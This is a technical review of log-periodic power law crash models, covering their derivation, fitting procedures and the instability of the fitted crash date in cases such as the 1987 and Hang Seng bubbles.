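# Do the dates fitted by log-periodic crash models predict crashes? The effects of unstable fits and fixed parameters

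## What is a log-periodic crash model, and what does its date mean?

A log-periodic crash model is a formula for the price of an asset during a speculative bubble. In the formula the price climbs ever faster towards a definite moment, and on the way it swings up and down in cycles that become shorter as the moment approaches. The physicist Didier Sornette and several co-workers brought the formula to financial markets in the mid-1990s, and analysts still use it: *Magnificent 7*, for instance, fits it to the shares of seven very large US technology companies. An analyst takes the prices so far, adjusts the formula until its curve runs as close to them as possible, and reads off the moment at which the curve becomes infinitely steep. Proponents treat that date as the most likely end of the bubble. How much the date can mean depends on the reasoning behind the formula, which is

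ln p(t) = A + (tc − t)^m · [B + C cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)]

Here p(t) is the price at time t, ln is the natural logarithm and tc is the fitted date. Papers usually call the model LPPL, for log-periodic power law, or LPPLS, where the S stands for singularity. A singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite, in this case the slope of the curve.

### From pressure tanks to the crash of 1987

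The formula comes from research on how materials break. Sornette, in *Predictability of catastrophic events*, describes its main industrial use, on pressure tanks of kevlar and carbon composites for the European rockets Ariane 4 and 5. As engineers load a tank, tiny cracks open in the wall and give off sound. As the cracks multiply and join up, the energy of the sound grows as a power of the time left before the tank bursts. Sornette's group also saw oscillations in this growth that quickened towards the end. The moment of failure is one of the numbers in the formula, so fitting it to the sound from an intact tank yields a forecast. Across about 50 tanks, the method predicted the breaking stress to within a few percent, using sound recorded 20% below that stress. A tank maker can test the method by bursting many tanks and comparing each forecast with the result, but nobody can do this with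 stock markets, where large crashes are few.

Two 1996 papers applied the formula to share prices. In *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*, Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud fitted it to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from July 1985 up to the crash of 19 October 1987. A plain power law fitted barely better than constant growth of about 30% a year, with the variance of the errors differing by a factor of 1.1. Adding the oscillations cut the variance by a factor of more than three, and the fitted date fell within a few days of the crash. In *Discrete Scaling in Stock Markets Before Crashes*, Feigenbaum and Freund independently arrived at the same formula by analogy with earthquakes and fitted it to the years before the Wall Street crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. For the calm years 1991 to 1994, the oscillations almost disappeared and the fitted date was in the past, which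 they took as support. However, the fitted value of ω, the parameter that sets the pace of the oscillations, was 8.06 for the two years before October 1987 and 12.94 for the eight years before it.

Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud located the 1987 date after the crash, and Feigenbaum and Freund used the actual crash dates as an input to their fits, so neither result was a forecast. Both are in-sample, meaning they show how closely a curve can follow the data that helped to choose it. An out-of-sample forecast uses only data from before the event and rules chosen without looking at the outcome. The distinction matters because the formula is so flexible. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026), a study of failing communication networks, reports that the formula matched plain power-law and logistic curves, which contain no oscillations, with an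 R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Close fits also occur in real prices when no crash follows. In *Predicting critical crashes?*, v. Bothmer and Meister fitted the formula to 4,761 overlapping stretches of the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. When they raised an alarm at every fit with a small error, a crash followed within a year about 4% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random alarms.

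Choosing where the data stop can also introduce hindsight. In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit ended each fitting window at the highest price before the crash, which nobody can identify as the peak until prices have fallen. Johansen and Sornette (1999) came closer to a forecaster's position in *Critical Crashes* by examining how early the pattern becomes visible. Data ending a year or more before October 1987 gave nothing conclusive, and the fitted dates were generally later than the actual crash.

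### From crash risk to a price formula

The 1996 papers took the formula from physics. *Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) derived it from an economic model, and the meaning of tc depends on that derivation. The derivation starts from the hazard rate h(t), which is the probability per unit of time that a crash happens in the next instant, given that it has not happened yet.

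Suppose a crash would wipe out a fraction κ of the price. The model describes an asset that pays no dividend, and it ignores interest and risk aversion, so traders will hold the asset as long as they expect, on average, neither gain nor loss. To meet this requirement, called the martingale condition, the price must rise at the rate κh(t) until a crash occurs, where h(t) is the crash hazard rate. If the possible loss is 20% and the chance of a crash is 1% each day, the price has to gain about 0.2% on every day without a crash. Ilinski objected that a model with zero expected return cannot describe a bubble, in which prices rise. Johansen and his co-authors replied that the zero is an average over crash and no crash, and that the return without a crash is positive and grows as a crash becomes more likely.

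Adding up these gains from a starting time t0 gives

ln[p(t)/p(t0)] = κ ∫ h(t′) dt′, taken from t0 to t.

The log-price has therefore risen by κ times the crash risk accumulated so far, and the shape of the price curve depends only on how the hazard rate grows.

For that growth the model relies on imitation. Each trader is in one of two states, such as buying or selling, and copies a few neighbours while also responding to a private random signal. When imitation is weak, pockets of agreement stay small. As it strengthens towards a critical level, agreement spreads over long distances, and the sensitivity of the whole market to a small push grows without limit, as a power law. Johansen and colleagues posit that the hazard rate behaves the same way when imitation drifts slowly up to the critical level, which it reaches at tc:

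h(t) = B′(tc − t)^(m−1)

An ordinary exponential has no such date, because a risk that doubles every 100 days never becomes infinite. But if the first doubling takes 100 days, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 days.

The oscillations need a further assumption, about who copies whom. On a flat grid where every trader has four neighbours, the hazard rate grows smoothly. On a hierarchical network, where most traders have two links and a few have a great many, the exponent of the power law can be a complex number, and a cosine appears:

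h(t) = (tc − t)^(m−1) · [B′ + C′ cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ′)]

Integrating this expression produces the price formula, with B = −κB′/m and C = −κC′/√(m² + ω²).

The model's weak point is the step from imitation to crash risk, which Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette assume. *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior* (2016) later supplied a possible basis for this step, a model in which traders form clusters and the hazard rate diverges as a power law, but only if a cluster's activity grows more than in proportion to its size. If activity is proportional to size, the hazard rate stays constant and there is no critical date.

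### What the parameters do

Apart from tc, the formula contains six numbers:

- A is the logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at tc.
- B, which is negative in a bubble, sets how far below that level the price lies at a given time.
- m, the exponent, sets how sharply growth speeds up towards tc.
- C sets the size of the oscillations.
- ω, the log-frequency, sets their pace.
- φ, the phase, shifts them along the time axis.

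*Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) explains why the exponent m has to lie between 0 and 1. If m were above 1, the hazard rate would shrink as tc approached, and there would be no bubble in the model's sense. If m were below 0, the price itself would become infinite. Between those limits, the hazard rate may become infinite at tc while the accumulated risk stays finite, so some chance always remains that the bubble ends without a crash. That chance is necessary because if a crash were certain by a known date, rational traders would sell ahead of it and the bubble could not form.

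The value of m makes a large difference within the permitted range. Without the oscillations, the expected daily return is proportional to (tc − t)^(m−1). When the time left before tc falls from 100 days to 10, the return rises 4.7-fold if m is 0.33 but only by about a quarter if m is 0.9. A curve with m close to 1 looks much like ordinary exponential growth.

Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, quote the values that earlier studies had found before many crashes: 0.33 ± 0.18 for the exponent and 6.36 ± 1.56 for ω. The value of ω determines the scaling ratio, λ = exp(2π/ω), which is the factor by which the time left to tc shrinks from one cycle to the next. For ω = 6.36 it is about 2.7. If one trough of the oscillation falls 269 days before tc, the next three fall 100, 37 and 14 days before it. The gaps between these troughs are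 169, 63 and 23 days, which shrink by the same factor.

This is how oscillations can carry information about a date. Someone who has seen three clean troughs, 169 and 63 days apart, can divide one gap by the other to get λ, and then divide the last gap by λ − 1 to find that 37 days remain. Real prices do not offer clean troughs, so analysts fit the whole curve by computer search instead. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* reports λ between 2.2 and 2.8 for seven of eight crashes and currency reversals, and its three authors regard the agreement as a key test of the theory. (Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud give 1.5 to 1.7 for 1987, but they count half a cycle at a time. Squaring their figures gives 2.3 to 2.9.)

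### The end of a bubble, which may not be a crash

In the derivation, tc is the end of a regime. Johansen and colleagues stress that the crash can come at any time before tc, which is only its single most probable moment. There is some probability of reaching tc without a crash, and the model does not cover anything after tc. Sornette and colleagues add that a bubble may end in a smooth transition to a new regime. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which considers the method for AI stocks, likewise links the theory to crash risk rather than to a fixed crash time.

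The date tc is the "most probable moment" for a crash in the sense that the hazard rate peaks there, but a bubble can still be likely to crash long before it. Take a bubble that would double the price over 750 days, with m = 0.33, no oscillations, and a crash of 25%. By the equations above, it has a 74% chance of crashing more than 100 days before tc, a 20% chance of crashing within the last 100 days, and a 6% chance of reaching tc without a crash. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette call an early crash "not very likely", which is wrong for these values. If the bubble is still intact 100 days before tc, the chance of a crash by tc is 76%, spread over the whole 100 days, and the chance of no crash is 24%.

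The fitted tc also has an estimation error. Sornette and colleagues treat it as the true tc, which is fixed, plus a random error. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit fitted prices up to the last peak before each crash. Their fitted date for 1929 is in March 1930, about five months after the October crash and four months after the market had reached its low. Their date for 1987 is in late September, about three weeks before the crash. Someone who accepts the model can explain the late date by saying that a crash may come before tc, and the early date by the error in the estimate.

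The model also excludes crashes set off by outside news (exogenous) and covers only those that grow out of a bubble from within (endogenous). Feigenbaum and Freund had already allowed that a sudden world event could cause a crash with no pattern before it. Sornette and colleagues report 49 exceptionally large market falls, of which 25 came from within, 22 came from outside events, and two were tied to the long Japanese decline after 1990. They put the share of crashes from within at about two-thirds, which is roughly right for their stock indices (19 of 31) but too high for the full list (25 of 49).

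Sorting crashes this way takes judgement. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette list the three largest falls of the Dow Jones between 1900 and 1994 as those of 1987, 1914 and 1929, and attribute such outliers to imitation among traders. These authors find it odd that the outbreak of the First World War, which preceded the 1914 fall, should have hit Wall Street harder than Pearl Harbor did. Another analyst could easily attribute the same crash to outside news. *Magnificent 7* classes policy interventions as outside shocks too, which would include many of the events that end bubbles in practice.

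This makes a failed forecast hard to recognise. If the fitted date is 1 March, a crash on 10 February is consistent with the forecast, because a crash may come early. If prices drift sideways from March, the bubble can be said to have ended smoothly. If they crash in January after a surprise from the central bank, the crash can be attributed to a cause outside the model. Only a price that keeps accelerating well past 1 March clearly contradicts the forecast, and even then an analyst can refit the formula and get a later date. To be testable, a forecast must state in advance an interval around tc, a definition of the end of a bubble, and a rule for outside shocks. Because the model gives only probabilities, a fair test needs many such forecasts.

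Forecasting with this model is odd because its rational traders already know the hazard rate and tc, and prices already reflect that knowledge. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette say that such traders could earn no abnormal profit from the date. The fit is useful only to an outsider who lacks the traders' knowledge and tries to recover it from prices.

### Can the crash risk be negative?

Most of the assumptions in the derivation are hard to check against prices. An easy one to check is that the hazard rate, a probability per unit of time, is never negative. Near tc the cosine takes every value between −1 and 1, so, as v. Bothmer and Meister worked out, the hazard rate stays non-negative only if its oscillating part is no larger than its smooth part, |C′| ≤ B′. In terms of the price formula, |C| may be at most |B| · m/√(m² + ω²). For m = 0.33 and ω = 6.36, that limits the oscillations to about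 5% of the power-law term. Larger oscillations make the fitted curve fall at times, and since the curve represents the expected price in the absence of a crash, a fall would imply a negative hazard rate.

v. Bothmer and Meister used the condition as a filter on their Dow Jones fits. Alarms that met it came within a year before a crash 26% of the time, against the 4.8% expected by chance. When they also required ω to lie between 7 and 13, the figure rose to 54%. They chose that range after seeing that ω clustered around 9 before crashes in the same data, so the 54% is an in-sample result. It also rests on very few events, since the index had four crashes by their definition and the alarms anticipated two of them, 1929 and 1987.

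Brée and Joseph checked 30 fits that Johansen and Sornette had published in support of the model and found that 18 violate this condition, because the fitted curve falls at some point. In the 1987 fit of Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit, for example, the oscillations are 7.4% of the power-law term, above the 4.5% limit for its m and ω. Brée and Joseph concluded that the proposed mechanism "must be incorrect", and that either the theory had to be replaced or the fits redone under the constraint.

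Sornette and colleagues called this criticism "well taken and convincing". They correctly noted that actual prices may dip during a bubble because the full model includes random noise, but noise averages out of the expected price, so it does not justify a fitted curve that falls. Their main answer was that some types of bubble may obey the martingale condition while others do not, and that the inequality can distinguish them. They add that most current work uses the inequality as a filter.

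Under this answer, tc can still mark the peak of crash risk if the bubble satisfies the inequality. If it does not, the formula may still fit the prices well, but the derivation no longer links the end of the curve to the end of the bubble, and tc is just the point where the fitted curve becomes vertical.

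## How is the date fitted, and which choices change it?

Analysts find the date by computer search. The search methods have improved a great deal since the 1990s, but the date still depends on choices the analyst makes before the search, such as the day the data start.

### Least squares with a search on top

Most analysts use least squares. For each day t in the fitting window, the computer takes the difference between the observed log-price and the curve, squares it, and adds up the squares:

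S = Σ [ln p(t) − F(t)]²

F(t) is the value the log-periodic formula gives for day t. The best fit is the set of seven parameters with the smallest S, and its tc is the fitted date.

Three of the seven parameters, A, B and C, are easy to find. Once tc, m, ω and φ have values, the power-law term and the oscillating term are known numbers for each day. The formula is then linear in A, B and C, so ordinary linear regression finds them by solving three equations with a single solution. The computer therefore searches only over the other four parameters.

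That search is hard because S has many local minima, which are combinations where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. A local optimiser, such as the Levenberg–Marquardt or Nelder–Mead algorithm, starts from one combination, moves downhill and stops at the first minimum it reaches. Analysts therefore run a broad search first. Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, describe the two best-known methods:

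- Taboo search keeps a record of the regions it has visited and avoids going back to them. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette kept its ten best candidates, ran Levenberg–Marquardt from each, and took the result with the smallest S.
- A genetic algorithm, which Jacobsson applied to the formula in 2009, starts from 50 random parameter sets. In each round it averages pairs drawn from the best 25 to make 25 new sets, and makes another 25 by adding random changes to existing ones. It keeps the best 50 of the 100 and repeats. Nelder–Mead then refines the result.

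Neither method guarantees the best fit, and both return some answer for any series, bubble or not.

Least squares is one choice of fitting method. It works best when the errors on different days are unrelated, but in these fits the price tends to stay on one side of the curve for days at a time. *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?* (2026) therefore fits Bitcoin and Ether prices from December 2016 to January 2018 with generalised least squares, which allows for such correlation, and maximum likelihood, as well as ordinary least squares. Geraskin and Fantazzini recommend fitting the series in reverse order, because random shocks accumulate over time and carry the price away from the curve. They report that simulations confirm the benefit, but do not show the simulations.

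### Removing the phase from the search

Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, made the search much easier with a piece of school trigonometry. They split the cosine in two:

C cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ) = C1 cos(ω ln(tc − t)) + C2 sin(ω ln(tc − t))

where C1 = C cos φ and C2 = C sin φ. For given tc, m and ω, both C1 and C2 multiply known columns of numbers. Regression now finds four parameters exactly (A, B, C1 and C2), and the search covers only three.

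The phase φ caused most of the difficulty in the old search because φ and ω together determine where the troughs fall. At 100 days before tc, ln(tc − t) is 4.6, so raising ω by 0.7 shifts the oscillation by half a cycle. If φ stays fixed, the peaks of the curve then land on the troughs of the data and S rises sharply. Raising ω further lowers S again. The old search space therefore had many false minima, which disappear when regression picks the best phase for every ω.

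*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, by Brée and Joseph, had reported the same ripples. Johansen and Sornette published ω to one decimal place, and for the 1997 Hong Kong bubble this rounding alone raised the curve's typical error from 436 to 532 index points.

Filimonov and Sornette counted the remaining minima by moving a six-month window along the Shanghai Composite index from July 1999 to May 2011. They let tc vary from 1 to 90 days after the end of each window and looked for minima with m between 0.1 and 0.9 and ω between 6 and 13. They never found more than three. Most windows that qualified as bubbles had a single minimum, and the formula fitted poorly in the windows with two or three. Twenty local searches from random starting points were enough to find them all, so Filimonov and Sornette consider taboo and genetic searches unnecessary. However,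 *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) recommends a broader search with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES as the better procedure.

Filimonov and Sornette also suggest finding the best m and ω separately for each candidate date tc. Plotting S against tc then shows how much worse the fit is at dates other than the best one.

The 2011 scheme leaves the model and its best fit unchanged, so an older search that found the true minimum would have given the same date. The scheme removes one source of disagreement, in which two analysts with the same data and rules get different dates because one search got stuck in a local minimum. The prices still determine tc only weakly at the true minimum, which is a property of the formula.

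### Neural networks

*Deep LPPLS* (Nielsen, Sornette and Raissi, 2024) replaces the search with neural networks, which are functions that a computer tunes on examples. One of the paper's two kinds of network is trained afresh on each price series. It outputs tc, m and ω, and regression gives the remaining parameters. Training reduces the squared error plus a penalty for values outside set ranges. The range for tc extends 20% of the window's length on either side of the window's end.

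The other kind is trained once, on artificial series of 252 points made from the formula plus random noise. Since the true parameters of these series are known, training can directly reduce the error in tc, m and ω. The trained network then estimates the parameters of a new series almost instantly.

On 250 further artificial series, the networks generally came closer to the true parameters than Levenberg–Marquardt did. At every error tolerance, the network trained afresh each time had a larger share of its estimates within the tolerance than Levenberg–Marquardt did. Yet the curves from all the methods fit the data almost equally well. A curve can therefore fit the prices as well as another and still give a worse date, so a small S is poor evidence that the fitted tc is right.

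The comparison favours the networks trained in advance, because the same procedure generated the training and test series. Such a network can learn which dates are common and predict a date near them when a series contains little information about its own. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the shared procedure may bias the results, and that real residuals have more structure than their artificial noise.

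They also tested three real cases: the Nasdaq index before its fall in 2000, a silver fund before the crash of 2011, and a Norwegian rockslide. For the Nasdaq, Levenberg–Marquardt gave dates that were too late and widely spread, while the network trained on the series itself mostly gave dates within the actual decline. However, they resampled each series to put 252 observations before the critical time, which requires knowing when the bubble ended.

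Later work has moved away from predicting crash dates. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on bubble labels from the log-periodic model. The transformer outputs a bubble score for each of the coming days. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* lists overfitting to past data and the way those labels are constructed among the model's weaknesses.

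### Start date, end date and search limits

Before any of these methods can run, the analyst has to choose:

- the start date of the fitting window;
- its end date;
- whether to fit the price or its logarithm;
- what counts as a crash;
- which values of m and ω to accept.

The start date matters because the formula describes only the bubble, and nobody knows exactly when a bubble began. Sornette and colleagues fitted the S&P 500 up to September 1987 from two start dates. The curve fitted from July 1985 followed prices reasonably well. The curve fitted from January 1980 did so until 1985, but was completely out of step with them for the last two years before the crash. They recommend fitting from many start dates instead of relying on one.

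A study of the Tehran stock exchange shows how these choices interact even with the 2011 scheme. Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets*, fitted the index before its crash of 9 August 2020, after which it lost about 42%. The computer tried every combination on a grid, with m from 0.1 to 1, ω from 6 to 13 and tc from 10 to 200 days after the last price. The data ended on the day of the crash. Four start dates gave these results:

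| Start of data | m | Fitted date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 0.10 | 7 September 2020 |
| January 2018 | 0.10 | 3 September 2020 |
| December 2018 | 0.10 | 7 September 2020 |
| December 2019 | 0.46 | 22 September 2020 |

Hosseinzadeh concludes that the model predicts a date close to the crash using only data from before it. But the analyst ended the data at the crash date, and the grid then allowed no date earlier than 19 August, so the fits could only determine how long after the crash tc would fall.

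In three of the four rows, m is also at the lowest value on the grid, which suggests that a grid with lower values would have given a smaller m. Such fits imply, absurdly, that the index would have risen more than 2,000-fold in the roughly four weeks between the crash date and tc, including about 300-fold on the last day. The curve matches past prices well because, with m so small, most of its rise comes at the very end.

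Short windows tend to fit better because there are fewer prices to match. To correct for this, Hosseinzadeh subtracts a term proportional to the window's length from the average squared error and picks the start date with the lowest result. This rule gives a start date in December 2019 or early January 2020. It selects the one fit with a plausible m, but that fit's tc is the furthest from the crash, 44 days after it. Ending the data 15 to 60 trading days earlier gave nearly the same start date, but that test does not show whether tc would also have stayed about the same.

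The study puts the end of a second bubble at 6 May 2023. Three of the four fitted dates for this bubble are 16 May, ten days later, which is the earliest date on the grid.

### Eleven crashes in Hong Kong

The most thorough check of these choices is Brée and Joseph's replication of earlier work on the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, from 1970 to 2008. Johansen and Sornette had fitted eight bubbles in the index without a precise rule for what counts as a crash. Brée and Joseph defined a crash as a fall of 25% within 60 weekdays from a peak that is the highest value in 262 weekdays, about a year.

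The rule found all eight original crashes and one more, in 1981. Tightening it enough to exclude 1981 would also have excluded three of the original eight (1978, 1994 and 1997). Crashes in 2000 and 2007, after the original studies, brought the total to 11.

Johansen and Sornette also chose some of the start dates by eye. They normally began at the lowest point after the previous crash, but in four of the eight cases they moved the start later, by 2 months for the 1971 crash, 37 months for 1978, 20 months for 1987 and 26 months for 1994. Johansen explained that they did this when the next bubble had not yet begun at the low point. Brée and Joseph found this reason clear for 1978, when prices had been flat for years, and for 1987, but not for 1971 or 1994. They still used the same start dates so that their results would be comparable.

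They then looked for the best fit to each bubble and checked it against the published ranges, 0.15 to 0.51 for m and 4.8 to 7.92 for ω. They counted 7 of the 11 best fits as inside these ranges, including the 1971 bubble, whose ω of about 4.3 is below the minimum.

The published ranges came from earlier crashes, including most of these, so only the 1981, 2000 and 2007 crashes test them on new cases. The best fits for 1981 and 2000 fell outside the ranges, and the 1981 fit had m = 2.41, which describes slowing growth. The 2007 fit fell within the ranges, with tc one day after the last price. This is about as early as tc could be, because the data stopped at the peak and tc has to come after the last price.

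In two cases a small difference in fit separated very different dates. The typical error here is the root mean square of the residuals:

| Last price | m | ω | Typical error (index points) | Days from last price to tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 1980 | 0.01 | 7.51 | 35.0 | 52 |
| 13 November 1980 | 0.05 | 6.79 | 35.6 | 26 |
| 13 November 1980 (published fit) | 0.29 | 7.24 | 37.0 | 3 |
| 28 March 2000 | 1.00 | 18.35 | 711 | 290 |
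| 28 March 2000 | 0.76 | 17.51 | 720 | 264 |
| 28 March 2000 | within range | 5.7 | 744 | 9 |

For 1980, Brée and Joseph reproduced the published fit, which put tc three days after the data end, but their best fit put it 52 days after. The typical errors of the two fits differ by 2 points, on an index that stood at 1,655. The best fit is less believable, because its curve reaches about 41,000 points at tc, 25 times the last price. The crash began from the peak on which the data end, so the published date was closer, and choosing the fit with the smallest error would have given a date about seven weeks late.

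For 2000, the best fit has m = 1, so apart from the oscillations it is a straight line with no acceleration. It places tc in January 2001. A fit inside the accepted ranges places tc on 6 April 2000, nine days after the peak, with an error about 5% larger. A researcher who discards fits outside the ranges therefore gets a date close to the crash, but one who takes the best fit's falling outside them as a sign that the model does not apply gets no date. Brée and Joseph lean towards the second reading, at least when m exceeds 1. Sornette and colleagues see merit in it, but answer that prices are too noisy for the smallest error alone to pick the right fit.

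The accepted ranges for the fitted parameters have also changed. Filimonov and Sornette accept m from 0.1 to 0.9 and ω from 6 to 13. Geraskin and Fantazzini call a lower limit of 6 for ω "rather strong", given that the range from earlier studies starts at 4.8. At least five of Brée and Joseph's seven successes would fail under the newer limits, because ω is between 4.3 and 5.7 for the 1971, 1978, 1987, 1989 and 2007 bubbles. This comparison does not show whether any such limits make the fitted date more reliable.

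Filimonov and Sornette also require |C| to be below 1 to keep the crash risk from going negative. This limit is far too weak for their version of the formula, because under the inequality of v. Bothmer and Meister the limit on |C| depends on the size of B.

### Price or log-price?

The formula describes the logarithm of the price because its derivation assumes that a crash wipes out a fixed fraction of the price. Johansen and Sornette nevertheless fitted the price itself for seven of their eight Hong Kong bubbles. They argued that a crash may instead wipe out a fraction of the excess over fundamental value, the price that a company's earnings would warrant. In that case the formula describes the price itself, provided the rise during the bubble is small compared with the excess at the bubble's start.

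Brée and Joseph showed that this condition often fails. The fundamental value cannot sensibly be negative, so the price's initial excess over it is at most the starting price. A price that more than doubles therefore breaks the condition. The price more than doubled in six of the eight bubbles, and Johansen and Sornette had fitted the raw price in five of those six. Before the 1987 crash, for example, the index had risen 5.3-fold.

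Sornette and colleagues replied that the model should be fitted to log-prices when the size of a crash is proportional to the price, and that Brée and Joseph, who define a crash as a 25% fall, were inconsistent in comparing fits on raw prices. They advise trying both log-prices and raw prices. For raw prices they recommend rescaling the errors, because the high prices late in a bubble would otherwise dominate the sum of squares.

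The reply is right about the model, but its criticism applies equally to the original studies. Brée and Joseph used raw prices, despite their own objections, to repeat what those studies did. They fitted both raw prices and log-prices only for the 1973 bubble. The best-fit ω fell outside its range in both cases, and m did so only with log-prices. The 52 days for 1980 and the 290 days for 2000 come from raw prices, and Brée and Joseph did not report what log-prices would have given.

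## Why can a small change in the data move the date so far?

Three peaks or three troughs in a price chart are enough to calculate a date. Liberatore (2010), in *Computational LPPL Fit to Financial Bubbles*, uses this shortcut to give the computer search a starting point. In 1,000 daily closes of the S&P 500 ending in June 2007, Liberatore picks the peaks on days 718, 916 and 988. The gaps between them are 198 and 72 days, so their ratio, λ, is 2.75, and the curve becomes vertical 72/(λ − 1) = 41 days after the last peak, on day 1029.

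If the middle peak had come ten days later, the gaps would be 208 and 62 days, and the date would be day 1014. If it had come ten days earlier, the date would be day 1051. Shifting one peak by ten days in a four-year series therefore moves the date 15 days earlier or 22 days later. The last price is from day 1000, so the time left at that point ranges from 14 to 51 days. The index peaked on day 1071.

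A least-squares fit uses all the prices, so no single peak has this much influence. The fitted date is still very sensitive to small changes in the data, partly because of the shape of the fit error around its minimum.

### A valley in the fit error

Near the best fit, S rises in every direction, like the ground around the lowest point of a valley. For small changes in the parameters,

S ≈ S_min + ½ Σ H_xy (x − x̂)(y − ŷ)

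Here x and y run over the seven parameters, x̂ and ŷ are their best values, and H_xy is the second derivative of S with respect to x and y. The 7 × 7 table of second derivatives is called the Hessian. It has seven perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each a fixed mixture of the parameters, and each direction has a curvature h (its eigenvalue). A step of length d along a direction raises S by ½hd². The smaller h is, the farther the parameters can move along that direction before the fit gets noticeably worse, and the farther noise in the prices can push the best fit.

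A model is sloppy when its curvatures differ by orders of magnitude. The term comes from Sethna and co-workers, who studied models with many parameters in fields such as biology. Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, applied the idea to the Hang Seng index before the crash of 1987. They fitted 834 days, which matches the number of weekdays in Brée and Joseph's window from July 1984 to 1 October 1987. They ran the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm from 20,000 starting points, kept the best result, and computed the seven curvatures of the average squared error. The table lists, for each direction, the parameters that make up most of it, largest first:

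| Log-prices: curvature | Main parameters | Raw prices: curvature | Main parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,600 | B | 1,110,000,000 | m |
| 1.12 | ω, A, m | 12,100,000 | C |
| 0.512 | C, m, ω | 1,490,000 | ω, φ |
| 0.356 | A, ω, m, C | 289 | φ, tc, ω |
| 0.103 | m, A, C | 31.3 | tc, φ |
| 0.0000448 | φ, tc, ω | 0.248 | B, A |
| 0.0000186 | tc, φ | 0.0065 | A, B |

For log-prices, the largest curvature of S is about 2.2 billion times the smallest, so the parameters have to move 47,000 times as far along the flattest direction as along the steepest to raise S by the same amount. The flattest direction is almost entirely a change in tc. One step along it makes the date 0.98 days later, lowers φ by 0.2 radians and raises ω by 0.03. With ω near 5.7, the value Brée and Joseph found for this bubble, these small changes in φ and ω keep the oscillations almost exactly in place, so two curves with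 slightly different dates stay together for three years and separate only in the last few weeks before tc.

Brée and colleagues found the same wide spacing between curvatures for every crash they fitted. For the Hang Seng crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2007, they also tracked the curvatures of the four parameters that need a search through the last 150 days before each crash. The spacing stayed large throughout, so the fits remained sloppy as the crashes approached. A change of variables fixes some sloppy models, but they argue that the known fix relies on a symmetry between parameters that the log-periodic formula lacks. More recently, *Quantitative Modeling of Speculative Bubbles, Crash Dynamics, and Critical Transitions* (2025) computed Hessians for five crashes of the Brazilian Bovespa index between 1999 and 2022 and also reported stiff (steep) and sloppy parameters. That study adds a forecast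 of the residuals to the fitted curve, which makes the curve follow prices more closely but provides no further information about tc.

### Days, years and radians

The size of a curvature depends on the units. A step of one day is a small change in a date, while a step of one radian is about a sixth of a full oscillation. If tc were measured in years instead of days, its curvature would be about 133,000 (365²) times as large. The 0.0000186 in the table would become about 2.5, and tc would be the main part of the second-steepest direction.

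The model is still sloppy when tc is measured in years. The overall spread in the log-price column stays at about one billion because a mixture of φ and ω replaces tc as the flattest direction. Units also explain why tc looks less flat for raw prices. A and B are then in index points, and one point hardly matters on an index of several thousand, so they fill the two flattest directions.

The units also matter for a result in *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles* (2015). Demos, Zhang and Sornette treated the start of the bubble as another parameter to estimate and used the Hessian to compare how well prices determine the start and the end. On many artificial series and four historical bubbles, they found "overwhelming evidence" that the start is much better determined. They were testing the theory that bubbles last because informed traders cannot agree on when the bubble began and so fail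 to attack it together. Their result favours the alternative that traders cannot agree on when it will end.

The start and end are both measured in days, so comparing them is fair. The other conclusion, that m and ω are very "rigid", is harder to interpret. A step of 1 in m is larger than the whole range that analysts accept, from 0.1 to 0.9, so m would look rigid next to a date in days even if the prices constrained it only weakly.

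The start of a regime can still be poorly determined, even if it is better determined than the end. Demos and Sornette (2017) show in *Lagrange regularisation approach to compare nested data sets* that the usual measure of fit is a poor guide to where a regime began. This measure is the squared error divided by the difference between the number of days and the number of parameters. They generated 20,000 series in which the slope of a straight line doubles 100 days before the end. The measure was lowest for a start about 90 days before the end, and it stayed between 0.134 and 0.135 for every start from 100 to 60 days before the end. It performs even worse with the log-periodic formula.

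To fix this, they apply the correction that Hosseinzadeh later used for the Tehran index, and set its size from the average slope of the measure across start dates. The corrected measure has a clear minimum at the true start of the straight-line series. The method also gives start dates that they consider reasonable for the bubbles that ended in 1987 and 2008. The start is easy to locate only after this correction, and the analyst has to estimate the size of the correction from the same data.

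The choice of start date also changes the other parameters. In the four Tehran fits by Hosseinzadeh, B ranged from −0.28 to −5.8 and A from 16.3 to 22.9, so the highest predicted price at tc was about 770 times the lowest.

### The scans over ω

Before the Hessian tables, Brée and Joseph examined the fit error more simply in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*. For the Hang Seng bubble before the 1989 crash, they moved m, ω, φ and tc away from their best values one at a time and recomputed A, B and C by regression. The error changed gradually with m, φ and tc but sharply with small changes in ω, and the other Hong Kong bubbles they studied gave similar results. They concluded that a search could easily miss the best ω, which they saw as a serious problem because the value of ω decides whether a fit counts as a crash warning.

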